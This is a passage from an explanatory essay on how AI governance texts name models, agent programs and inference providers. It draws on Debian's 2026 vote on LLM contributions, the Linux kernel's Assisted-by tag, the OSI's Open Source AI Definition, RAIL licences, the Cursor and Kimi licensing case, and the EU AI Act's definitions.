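Naming the part also leaves open what the duty requires. "Inference providers must protect confidential prompts" makes clear who is responsible, but a provider could claim to comply while keeping every prompt for five years in an encrypted archive. The rule still needs a time limit, an exception for legal orders if the drafter wants one, and a way to verify deletion, which a customer cannot observe.

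Sun and colleagues warn that an unclear boundary between model and system leads to "misallocated obligations, duplicative compliance burdens, and enforcement gaps". Duplicate burdens and enforcement gaps can also occur when the boundaries are clear, if nobody coordinates the duties. The developer, the provider and the program's maker might each have to install a filter against the same harmful request, while none of them has to check what happens when the program connects to a customer's email. Where a rule's purpose is wider than any one part, Sun and colleagues would add the missing cases explicitly, without changing the technical meaning of "model". For instance, a regulator worried about addictive recommendations could name recommendation systems in the rule, including those with no identifiable model.

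## Free-software projects: rules for contributions made with AI

A volunteer free-software project can make rules only for its own contributors, not for model developers or inference providers. Those rules can cover what contributors submit and how they produce it. Whether a rule says "AI" or uses a narrower term determines what contributors have to check before submitting a change.

Debian, whose volunteers assemble a free operating system mostly from other people's software, publicly debated that choice in 2026. Its developers settle contested questions by general resolution, a vote open to all of them. In February, Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft resolution that would allow "AI-assisted contributions" on certain conditions.

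### The February argument over a word

Russ Allbery asked anyone drafting a proposal to describe precisely which technologies it would affect. He called AI "a marketing term that is essentially devoid of meaning". He had seen people apply it to traditional programs that involve no training and, in philosophical discussions online, to human beings, ecosystems and the physical universe. He argued that a durable policy could not be based on a word whose meaning changes from one message to the next. He thought "LLM" had at least some defined meaning, although he would have liked people to be more specific even there.

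In an earlier discussion, Allbery (2024) said that Debian needed no new policy on AI because it already had ways to stop someone who was overwhelming colleagues with poor work.

Sean Whitton also wanted the draft to say "LLM". He suggested listing separate uses, from searching and reviewing code to writing it, so that voters could allow some and reject others. Nussbaum preferred "AI" because it covers all three parts of a coding assistant. His preference was reasonable because "LLM", read strictly, names only the model, so a contributor could ask whether a rule about LLMs applies to the program that edits the files or to the company that receives them.

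Whitton agreed that including all three made sense, but noted that they were still parts of one kind of AI. He suggested "LLMs and surrounding tooling", which addresses Nussbaum's concern without covering every other technology that people call AI. None of the proposals that later reached the ballot used the phrase.

Gunnar Wolf objected that "AI" lumps together too many uses. Debian already distributes packages with trained weights for playing chess and editing images, while the dispute was about code written by an LLM. Nussbaum wanted a term that covers every part of a coding assistant, which "AI" does. Wolf's objection was also right, because the term covers chess programs too.

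In reply, Nussbaum described the chain himself, from the agent program through the provider and the model to the training data. He noted that a ballot could offer choices based on how free the tools are. A developer might then accept an open-source agent program with an open-weight model but reject a fully proprietary combination. He doubted that this vote needed the distinction, and pointed out that no other project with a similar policy had drawn it. Other projects' practice is a weak reason for Debian to leave the distinction out, since Debian exists to promote free software.

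In his reply to Allbery, Nussbaum had gone further and said that the specific technology did not matter much, because the proposal was really about automated tools that analyse and generate code. He linked to an experimental version that named no technology at all. He thought the same text would suit any powerful new tool with the same drawbacks: private companies mostly control it, it needs a lot of computing power, and nobody offers a fully free alternative. (People can run open-weight models freely but cannot rebuild them.) He compared the problem to Linux's past use of BitKeeper, a proprietary program for tracking changes to code. He also asked whether Debian should ignore reports of security flaws because a proprietary scanner had found them.

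Nussbaum asked where a stance against tools would end, since automated testing also uses computing power and some contributors work on non-free hardware. If Debian wanted to avoid all assistance, should it forbid spellcheckers and syntax highlighting? These examples count against a rule about "tools" or "assistance", but much less against one that names LLMs, because syntax highlighting is clearly not an LLM.

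Andrea Pappacoda thought that the technology mattered a lot. In his view, people who complain about AI object to what creating these models does to free software, society and the environment, not to someone getting help from a tool. A text that names no technology cannot express that objection, because two identical contributions can come from models with very different histories.

Pappacoda was also uneasy about banning LLMs, because a ban would cover a free language model he was working on. Debian would be able to build the model in its regular way, training data included, and he expected many critics of LLMs to welcome it. Aigars Mahinovs complained instead that "LLM" was too narrow. He wrote that a product such as Claude combines many models, some of which handle more than text, with layers of software that are not language models. He favoured regulating the output, whatever technology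 produced it.

"LLM", which Allbery had offered as a more precise term than "AI", was thus too broad for Pappacoda and too narrow for Mahinovs. To meet Pappacoda's objection, a rule would have to address how the developer trained the model, such as "no code from models whose training data is secret". Mahinovs wanted a rule about what Debian receives.

Whitton and Nussbaum also disagreed about uses of LLMs. Whitton thought a developer might accept an LLM as a fancy find-and-replace but reject code it had generated, though he admitted nobody could detect the difference. Nussbaum answered that all the problems arise as soon as a change adds lines. He was willing to exclude "vibe coding", in which someone describes what they want and never really looks at the code, but he felt his draft already excluded it by requiring contributors to understand their changes.

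The thread had reached 67 messages by the end of February, according to Debian's list archive (2026), and it led to no immediate vote. LWN, a news site for free-software developers, titled its March article "Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions". In a comment titled *Reasonable policy, a lot of people are still gaining experience with this*, the reader koverstreet (2026) wrote that projects had bad, low-effort contributions long before LLMs. That is an argument for judging the contribution and ignoring the tool, and Debian eventually adopted a similar position.

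### Chess weights, spam filters and game opponents

Wolf's mention of chess weights touched on an older dispute, which Nussbaum called an entirely different topic. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), which Mo Zhou proposed that April, concerned the model files that Debian itself distributes. It covered "AI models" released under a free licence without the original training data or training program. Under the proposal, such files would have failed the Debian Free Software Guidelines, the project's test of what counts as free, so Debian could not have put them in the main section of its archive. The proposal left open whether they could go into the separate "non-free" section. Wolf and Pappacoda were among its eight seconders, but Zhou withdrew it.

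This wording already named one part, the trained model, because it applied to files of weights regardless of who ran them or which program called them. The remaining trouble came from the word "AI". There was doubt about whether the resolution would cover spam filters, and a warning that "AI" would mean something else in five years.

Many spam filters learn from messages that people have marked as junk, and store a number for how suspicious each word is. The messages are private, so whoever distributes the numbers can rarely publish the messages with them. If these numbers count as an "AI model", the resolution would have kept an ordinary mail tool's data out of the main archive. A text about "numbers learned from data that the package does not include" would clearly have covered the spam filter, and developers would have had to decide whether they wanted that result.

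Fedora, another free operating system, had the same problem with a rule that AI features should be opt-in, meaning off until the user turns them on. The objection was that players have called computer-controlled opponents in games "AI" for decades, so the rule, read literally, would switch off the opponent in a chess program. If the aim is to stop software from sending people's data away without their consent, the rule could refer to "features that send data to a model on someone else's machine", which would not cover the chess opponent.

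### Eight proposals in August

In August 2026, Debian held a vote titled "LLM usage in Debian". Of its 1,045 developers, 425 ranked eight proposals and "none of the above" (Debian, 2026). Under the voting system, an option wins if it beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. The table draws on the full texts in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

| Option | What it mainly regulates | Rule on confidential data | Result against "none of the above" |
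|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban LLM contributions | The tool: no "use or assistance" | None | 144 to 257 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | The submitter, who should disclose significant use | No tools that send data to "untrusted providers" | 267 to 139 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | The tool, with a strict rule for messages to people | None | 176 to 230 |
| 4. Accept for Debian's own work | The submitter, who should mark assisted work | No "cloud-based AI" | 259 to 146 |
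| 5. Responsible use | The submitter | No disclosure to "third-party AI services" without authorisation | 281 to 126 |
| 6. A cautious approach | The submitter, with advice to avoid the tool | Particular care with "external generative AI services" | 276 to 133 |
| 7. Created by humans | The output | None | 213 to 192 |
| 8. Avoid LLMs for the climate's sake | The tool, by advice only | None | 225 to 176 |

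Option 5 beat every other option. Nussbaum's proposal, option 2, came closest, losing 203 to 148. The ban needed three votes in favour for every vote against because it would have changed Debian's Social Contract, a founding document, but it did not get even a simple majority.

All eight texts specify LLMs or generative AI somewhere, which is part of what Allbery had asked for. None distinguishes between open-weight and closed models, or between free and proprietary agent programs. The ban would have covered Pappacoda's freely trained model like any other.

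Options 1 and 7 show how much can depend on what a rule regulates. Suppose a developer asks an LLM to explain a fault, understands the explanation and then writes the repair unaided. Option 1, the ban, would forbid this because the LLM assisted, while option 7 would allow it because none of the model's output enters Debian. In the direct comparison, 230 voters preferred option 7 and 95 preferred the ban. The Social Contract may explain some of that gap, since a Debian developer noted in *Programming and GR 2026 002* that a change to it is deliberately hard to reverse.

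Option 7 also defines generative AI without reference to how the technology works, as producing output "of a nature that would ordinarily be produced and consumed by humans". This definition would still work after the move from text-only to multimodal models that worried Mahinovs. It could also cover a simple script that fills in a standard packaging template, since a person would otherwise have written that text.

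The four proposals that mainly regulate the submitter did best against "none of the above". Option 5 holds every contribution to the same standards "regardless of how and with which tools" its author produced it. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit. The proposal encourages them to disclose AI use but does not require it. Anyone who plans a mass change, such as hundreds of automated bug reports, should discuss it first and have a person oversee it. Fedora's Council considered a similar text, under which contributors may use AI assistance but must take responsibility for the result.

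A submitter can reasonably answer for the code's quality, because reading and testing it will reveal many faults. Copyright is harder to answer for, because the submitter cannot inspect a closed model's training data and may not recognise a passage that the model has memorised. The ban's supporters argued that Debian rejects human work with an unclear licence and should make no exception for LLMs. Option 5 takes no position on the legal question and tells contributors to avoid material whose status they "cannot reasonably justify". A rule about the model's origins might have helped with copyright, because a contributor who uses a model with published training data could at least search that data for a match.

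Some voters wanted Debian to say more about the AI industry. Hertzog (2026), in *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*, considered option 5 basically the status quo and ranked four others above it because it did not acknowledge concerns about how companies build AI. He suggested that Debian could later discourage LLMs from companies that behave unethically, though he was unsure whether any good ones existed. Such a rule would apply to suppliers and could still allow Pappacoda's project.

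Option 8 is the best argument for a broad term. Its supporters objected to who promotes the technology, how companies train it, and what its use does to the climate. They said they had no concern with the technology itself, which they described as "just maths" and training material. People who object to the training, the running and the business all at once gain little by separating them. Option 8 was also only a position statement, so nobody would have been penalised in a doubtful case, such as a contributor running a small model on a laptop.

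### Where the proposals name the provider

The proposals that deal with confidential data are more specific there. Debian receives reports of security flaws that it must keep secret until a fix is ready. A contributor who pastes one into a chatbot has disclosed it, and reviewing the contribution afterwards cannot undo that. Each of the four texts therefore has wording meant to describe the inference provider, but the different wordings would lead to different results.

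Suppose a Debian developer rents a server in a data centre and runs an open-weight model on it. Option 4's ban on "cloud-based AI" would forbid using the model for a secret report. Option 5 would probably allow this, because the developer runs the model and no third party offers an AI service. The server's owner could in principle still read its memory, so option 4 is safer here.

As with the law firm's local model, details of the flaw could leak if the agent program includes them in a web search. Neither wording clearly covers this, because the model is local and a search engine is not obviously an "AI service". Option 2 covers it better by forbidding tools that "transmit data to untrusted providers", which include the agent program if the search company counts as a provider. But it does not define "untrusted", so developers could disagree about whether Google is trusted.

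Option 5 does include a general duty to take care when setting up workflows with these tools, and Debian's other privacy rules still apply. A developer who leaked a report through a search query would struggle to argue that the resolution permitted it.

### Linux: from the agent and model to "LLM"

Linux is the kernel, or core program, of operating systems such as Debian and Fedora. Its developers propose changes, called patches, by email. An accepted patch becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history. The commit's message ends with tags. A person uses one of them, "Signed-off-by", to certify that they have the right to submit the work.

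In 2025 Linux developers discussed how to credit help from an LLM. LWN reported that a developer named Levin had tried the tag "Co-developed-by", and that David Hildenbrand thought a new tag, "Assisted-by", would be more appropriate. Corbet (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Documentation for 7.0*, announced in February that the rules were going into the documentation for Linux 7.0. Torvalds released that version on 12 April (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.0*). Contributors were to write "Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION", optionally followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools.

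Few rules name both the agent and the model so explicitly, but the format left out the inference provider. The documentation's example was "Claude:claude-3-opus", which puts the name of a family of models where the agent program should be. A commit from June 2026 has the tag "Claude:claude-opus-4-6", so readers can't tell from it whether the contributor used Claude Code or another program.

After Jori Koolstra followed the documentation and used the tag to name the model in some clean-up commits, another developer, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked on 1 July why the project needed such detail. He saw no use for the information and was irritated that the project's history had begun to work like a free advertising platform for AI companies. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, but proposed "Assisted-by: LLM" as a compromise.

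Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons for the longer tag. Developers could use it to find the commits that a particular model might have tainted if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether the tag would prove useful for either purpose.

These purposes require different information. To respond to a copyright ruling, the developers would need to know the model's version. A run of security flaws could come from the model, the agent program or a host that ran the model badly, so the tag would ideally identify all three. Theodore Ts'o wrote that the choice of program was becoming quite relevant, since people can use one program with different models. But he opposed requiring the model's name, because some developers work with unreleased products whose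 names are secret.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted the tag for another reason, which was to know when to review a patch differently from one that a person had written alone. He didn't care which name the tag contained, and had even told a critic to make one up, so "LLM" is enough for his purpose.

The records were also too patchy for reliable tracing. Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. The networking maintainers estimated that a third to a half of the patches for their part of 7.3 seemed to be minor AI-driven fixes. That estimate is an impression and covers one area of a different version, but it suggests that many contributors did not use the tag. At least one maintainer was removing the tag from patches before accepting them. Corbet said that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful" and that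 the project should either enforce this one or drop it.

Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, hesitated to apply Brauner's change without evidence of agreement. He reposted it on 22 July and asked the project's technical advisory board for its opinion. He applied it on 3 August, according to the commit log of the Linux kernel (2026). Torvalds merged it on 20 August for Linux 7.3, with Corbet's description of it as a "(hopefully) consensus change". The official reason, in the final text of Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, is that model names gave companies free advertising while adding "little or no useful information".

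If Corbet's copyright scenario ever occurs, the change will make it harder to find the affected commits. The developers will have a list of commits in which someone disclosed using an LLM, but they will have to ask each contributor whether it was the model in question. This is probably a small problem, because someone who sues over copied code normally has to show which code it is, and the developers can then search for that code directly.

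Many participants cared more about how a contributor had used an LLM than about which one. Boris Burkov listed seven degrees of help, from having an LLM write the whole patch to learning something from the AI summary above a page of search results. He used the tag when an LLM had written the patch, but not when it had only helped to debug or review his work, because tagging that too would mark almost every patch. Laurent Pinchart, whose message quotes the list, thought most people in the discussion considered how the LLM was used the most important information. Hildenbrand drafted a version with a short description after the tag, such as "translate patch description".

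The version that went into Linux 7.3 has no such description. It also doesn't specify which of Burkov's seven degrees count as assistance, so two honest contributors can do the same work and tag it differently. That ambiguity comes from the word "assisted", so a more exact name for the technology would not remove it.

### Rules that address the assistant itself

Also unusually, some of the kernel's documentation is addressed to the AI software itself. A notice in *[PATCH v2] docs*, the December 2025 patch that introduced these rules, begins "If you are an LLM or AI-powered coding assistant, you MUST read". The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by" tags, since only a human can legally certify the work. It also gives a procedure for finding and repairing bugs, and bars the assistant from sending anything itself.

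A program cannot legally be the addressee of a rule, and the documentation makes the human submitter fully responsible. The instructions can still work if the agent program loads them into the prompt. Willy Tarreau, who added the bug-finding procedure in August, argued that AI assistants tend to follow instructions better than people do. He tried the procedure on Anthropic's Opus 5 and on a version of Qwen running under the agent program Hermes, and reported that both followed it exactly.

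Tarreau's commit is dated one day after the project stopped asking contributors to name their models, but he named both models and, for Qwen, the agent program. These details are useful because another model might not follow the same instructions, and another program might never load them. To be sure that no assistant sends email, each contributor still has to block access to the mail account in the agent program's settings.

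## Software licences: which part the terms cover

Debian could vote on "LLM usage" without deciding whether the term meant the weights or the program that calls them. A licence has to be more exact, because it is a rights holder's permission to copy, change or pass on a work, and nobody can rely on that permission without knowing which work it covers.

The term "open-source AI" leaves unclear which part the licence covers. A company that uses it for its coding assistant may have published the agent's source code, the model's weights, the training code, the training data, or any combination of them. A programmer can use the agent's source code to remove a feature that sends usage data to the vendor, and the weights to run the model at home or fine-tune it. Finding out whether the model was trained on a particular book usually requires the training data.

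A company may also license each part on different terms. Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, gave FOSS Force (2025) the example of DeepSeek. Some DeepSeek releases combined software under an approved open-source licence with weights under a custom licence that restricted their use. Brock thinks openness has a clear meaning only for components such as software, data, models and weights. She would keep the existing definitions for software and data and add a new one for models. OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can.

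### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that approves open-source software licences, wrote a single definition instead. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, carries over the four freedoms of free software: anyone may use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. People need the right materials to do these things, so the developer has to publish:

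- the parameters, including the weights, under terms that the OSI has approved
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the training data
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The data information must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and labelled it. It must also list the data that others can download or buy, and where to get it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on, but they may describe private data, such as patient records, without publishing it.

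The definition deliberately makes no distinction between a system, a model and a set of weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* introduced a paragraph that put models and weights under the word "system". As a result, a developer who publishes only a file of weights cannot avoid the other requirements by advertising "open-source weights". The broad term works well here, but only because the definition specifies the materials the developer has to hand over.

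In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Bradley Kuhn (2024) of the Software Freedom Conservancy objects that the definition lets too much of the training data stay unpublished. Without that data, he argues, the public cannot reproduce the process that built the system. He blames the OSI's decision that a definition that no existing system could meet would be pointless, which he thinks favoured the companies that had already built AI systems. He isn't certain that only public, freely licensed training data would be acceptable. He thinks the question may take a decade to answer, and that the OSI should have published recommendations in the meantime.

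Part of the reply from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) is that developers can't always legally publish the data they train on. Patients may consent to training on their medical records but not to publication. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU law permits some training on copyrighted works without permitting the developer to distribute copies. The OSI expects that open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche if the definition required developers to release all their training data.

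The other part of the reply is that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from the data. The evidence for this is thin. Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) studied four systems and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share them. Training datasets ended up in the category "maybe required". The OSI says it then drew the line "arbitrarily" just above that category, to test whether a definition that didn't require the datasets would still exclude models such as Meta's Llama.

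It did exclude Llama 2, along with Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Of the five models that passed, only T5 came from a large company, Google. Kuhn's suspicion that the definition serves the industry is therefore hard to reconcile with the results, but his point about reproducibility stands. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) illustrates the value of open-source AI with Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. Using the full dataset, researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. A model trained partly on unpublished data could meet the definition and still not allow the same experiment.

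Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, has a different objection. He told FOSS Force that if an AI remembers a conversation, its user becomes a contributor, and most people would rather keep their conversations private. This seems to confuse the model's weights with a chatbot's "memory", which is usually stored text that the service or the agent program adds to later prompts. A developer can publish the weights without publishing any of that text. Private conversations become part of the model only if somebody trains it on them.

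The definition is also hard to check. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems that described themselves as open, and most could not finish because they could not find the documents. The OSI decided to keep approving licences but not to certify individual systems. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that checking compliance has to include the systems themselves. Debian already works this way with ordinary software. It judges pieces of software, not licences, as a commenter explained in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, in the discussion that followed lumin (2025) about a resolution on models that was later withdrawn. Debian may reject one of two programs with the same licence because some of that program's source code is missing.

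Carlo Piana, an OSI board member, said in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that the definition left room for flexibility because people's understanding of AI was still limited. Kuhn doubted that the OSI could tighten it later, once companies had come to rely on it. The OSI planned to update the definition by the last quarter of 2026, according to Joomla Community Magazine. In October it was still collecting opinions, at meetings announced in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, still links to version 1.0 of the definition.

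### Licences with the part in their name

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, forbid particular uses and require anyone who passes the work on to forbid them too. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* proposes that each licence's name should show what these restrictions cover.

| Letter | What the restrictions cover | Nearest of the three parts |
|---|---|---|
| D | Training data | None, although the data shaped the model |
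| A | An application or service, including remote access through an API | The agent program or the inference provider's service |
| M | Weights, including copies saved during training | The trained model |
| S | Source code | Whichever part the code belongs to |

A RAIL-MS covers a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means the work is free of charge and recipients may license their own versions under other terms, as long as they keep the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes an online generator that makes people choose what they are licensing before it produces any text, so they cannot just license "the AI".

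Even this scheme puts an assistant's program and the service behind it under one letter, A. The name "RAIL-A" alone doesn't show whether the restrictions apply to software on a laptop or to access to a server. M is clearer but leaves some doubt about the code that comes with a model. Under the OpenRAIL-M of BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, people may copy and change that code without the use restrictions. The version from BigCode, a related project for programming models, excludes source code from the licence entirely, according to ScanCode LicenseDB.

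BigScience's licence forbids 13 uses, including impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Restrictions like these conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and BigCode acknowledges in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its licence is not open source. The OSI's reviewers thought that BLOOM would meet their definition if its developers changed the licence. They failed Mixtral because required components were missing, although Mistral had released its weights under the permissive Apache licence.

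### When running a model counts as distributing it

A company can sell access to a model without giving customers a copy, so it could ignore licence conditions that applied only to people who hand out copies. BigScience's licence therefore defines distribution to include "providing the Model as a hosted service", for example through an API or a website. An inference provider that hosts a model under this licence must include the use restrictions in its customer agreements as enforceable terms and give customers a copy of the licence.

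Free-software developers had met a similar gap years earlier. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code. But someone could modify a GPL program and run it on a server for thousands of users without sharing the source code, because the users never received a copy of the program. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, covers this case. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains that the AGPL adds one requirement to the GPL. Anyone who modifies a program and lets others use it on a server must also let those users download the source code of that version.

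| | AGPL | BigScience OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duty | Letting others use a modified version over a network | Hosting the model, modified or not |
| What the operator owes | The source code of the modified version | Use restrictions in the customer's contract, and a copy of the licence |
| Can the operator keep its improvements secret? | No | Yes |
| Does the licence forbid particular uses? | No | Yes |

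The AGPL protects users, who can take the improved program and run it themselves, whereas OpenRAIL-M is meant to protect the people a customer might harm. A host could fine-tune an OpenRAIL-M model, keep the new weights to itself and still comply.

Applying the AGPL to a model would raise the question of what a model's source code is, which the OSI tried to answer. Applying it to the software that runs a model is simpler. If a host modifies that software, its users can demand the modified code, but this gives them no claim to the weights the software loads.

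OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation published in 2025, is a licence written for models, and it avoids most of these questions. It covers a model and any data, documentation and software the developer supplies with it. Recipients may do almost anything with the package, and the licence places no conditions on outputs, so a host has no use restrictions to pass on. The licence doesn't have to define exactly where the model ends, because the same permission applies to the model and everything supplied with it. A broad term suits a permission like this because it leaves fewer gaps for the user to worry about, but a restriction has to specify what people must not do and with which part.

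### The same code by three routes

An inference provider's terms of service are a contract with its customers and can include rules about passwords, payment and filters that would make no sense in a licence for a file. In its terms, Hugging Face (2022), a company that stores and runs models, defined its inference service separately from models and datasets. Someone who only downloads a model from such a company still has to look up the licence that the model's developer chose.

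Many providers also use their terms to restrict what customers do with outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. This restriction is contractual and covers text that has already left the provider's machines.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a coding model under OpenRAIL-M and also sells access to the model under terms of service that ban training competitors. A programmer asks for a function that converts dates and gets the same 20 lines through the developer's API, through an independent host, and from the weights on a home computer. The programmer uses Mistral's agent program, Vibe, each time. Its Apache licence covers Vibe itself and gives Mistral no claim to the 20 lines.

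| | Developer's API | Independent host | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The developer's | The host's | None |
| Model licence | The developer can offer its own service on other terms | Binds the host, which must put the use restrictions into the customer's contract | Binds the programmer directly |
| Training a competing model on the outputs | Forbidden | Allowed unless the host forbids it, with the use restrictions attached | Allowed, with the use restrictions attached |
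| Who can end access | The developer | The host | Nobody, in practice |

OpenRAIL-M defines derivatives broadly enough to include any model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, so the use restrictions apply to that model too. The programmer could train a rival model on 10,000 generated functions but would have to forbid its users to give medical advice with it.

The licence can also apply to the 20 lines themselves. It forbids placing generated content, including code, anywhere without stating that a machine generated it. If the programmer contributes the function to Debian, Debian only encourages disclosure, but the model's licence requires it. A programmer who used the developer's API would have to read the terms of service to find out whether the same duty applied. In all three cases, if the 20 lines copy somebody's existing program, that person's copyright also matters,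 and neither the provider nor the model's developer can waive it.

A stranger who finds the function in a public repository has not agreed to anyone's terms of service, so the developer can't sue for breach of contract if the stranger trains a competing model on it. A claim under the model's licence would also be uncertain. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that copyright largely doesn't protect weights or outputs, so such licences may have no rights to grant. The OSI takes no position on whether copyright protects weights. Its definition asks for approved "terms" instead of a licence because weights might be free without one.

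If that argument is right, the provider is in a much stronger practical position than the developer. A provider that suspects a customer of training a competitor can close the account without proving anything in court. In its licence, BigScience reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither provision has much effect on a model file stored on an offline computer.

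### Cursor, Fireworks and Kimi

Composer 2 combined parts from three companies in March 2026. Anysphere, which controls the agent program, built the model for Cursor on Kimi K2.5, a base model that Moonshot trained and published. Anysphere accessed Kimi K2.5 through servers run by Fireworks.

Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Anysphere, later said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Anysphere's own training.

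Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, very permissive software licence. According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the modification requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the interface. Cursor's reported revenue was above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold. Some Moonshot employees publicly called Cursor's omission of the name a violation, then deleted their posts.

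On 20 March Moonshot instead congratulated Anysphere and wrote that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). That makes a breach less likely, because a rights holder can give a business customer different terms from those it offers the public. But the company did not say in the statement whether the agreement waived the display condition or who had signed it. The question remained relevant in May, when Anysphere released Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5 (Digital Applied, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

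Without a separate agreement, Anysphere could have argued that Composer 2 was no longer Kimi. Robinson's figure would not have helped that argument much, since the share of computation does not measure how much of the original remains. OpenRAIL-M would have ruled out the argument, because it covers any model that starts from the original's weights, however much training follows.

The display condition is part of a licence for weights, but only the company that controls the interface can carry it out. Fireworks could not have put a label on Cursor's screen. The condition sensibly refers to the commercial product and its size, so the duty falls on Anysphere even though it never trained the base model. But a label naming the model, like the AI bill of materials that the House chairs proposed, would not have shown users which companies received their code.

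## The EU AI Act: two regulated objects and a chain of roles

Moonshot could make demands of Anysphere only because Anysphere had used Moonshot's weights. A statute can bind companies that have agreed to nothing, but it has to define which companies it covers. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates two objects, the AI system and the general-purpose AI model. It assigns duties by role, such as supplying a model or using a system at work. Inference providers and makers of agent programs have to work out which of these roles, if any, they have.

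In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed several dates and changed some duties, but it did not change the main definitions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current wording.

| Term | Article | Meaning, slightly shortened |
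|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3(1) | A machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Provider | 3(3) | Whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name |
| Deployer | 3(4) | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes |
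| Distributor | 3(7) | Anyone else in the supply chain, apart from an importer, who makes an AI system available in the EU |
| General-purpose AI model | 3(63) | A model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many systems |
| General-purpose AI system | 3(66) | A system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes |
| Downstream provider | 3(68) | The provider of a system that includes a model, whether its own or another company's |

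Recital 97, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act's articles, explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A folder of weights on a disk is therefore only a model, but the weights become part of a system when someone connects them to a chat page or an agent program. An agent program with no model attached is presumably neither a model nor an AI system, since it infers nothing by itself.

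The recital also lists downloads and APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. A company that sells API access is therefore supplying a model, although the word "interface" might suggest a system. The distinction matters because several of the Act's roles, including deployer and distributor, exist only for systems.

### Why a law about systems came to cover models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act covered only AI systems, and its strictest rules depended on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a commentary on the finished law, links the later addition of rules for models to the rapid spread of generative AI. A model that can write poems, code and letters has no single purpose on which to base such rules. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model may also not know what data the developer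 trained it on.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a related reason. Companies that build on a model need to understand it, both to make their products work and to meet their own duties. Article 53 therefore requires the model's provider to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build systems on the model
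- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Only the developer can do most of this properly. Under the 2021 proposal, a developer that published weights and sold no product could have had no duties. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

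A company that builds its own model into its own product has both sets of duties. Anthropic, for example, is responsible for Claude as a model and for Claude Code as a system.

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. The European Commission accepts licences with proportionate, safety-related limits on use, so a licence like OpenRAIL-M might qualify even though the OSI would not call it open source. A licence that requires companies above a certain size to get separate permission would not qualify.

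### What counts as an AI system

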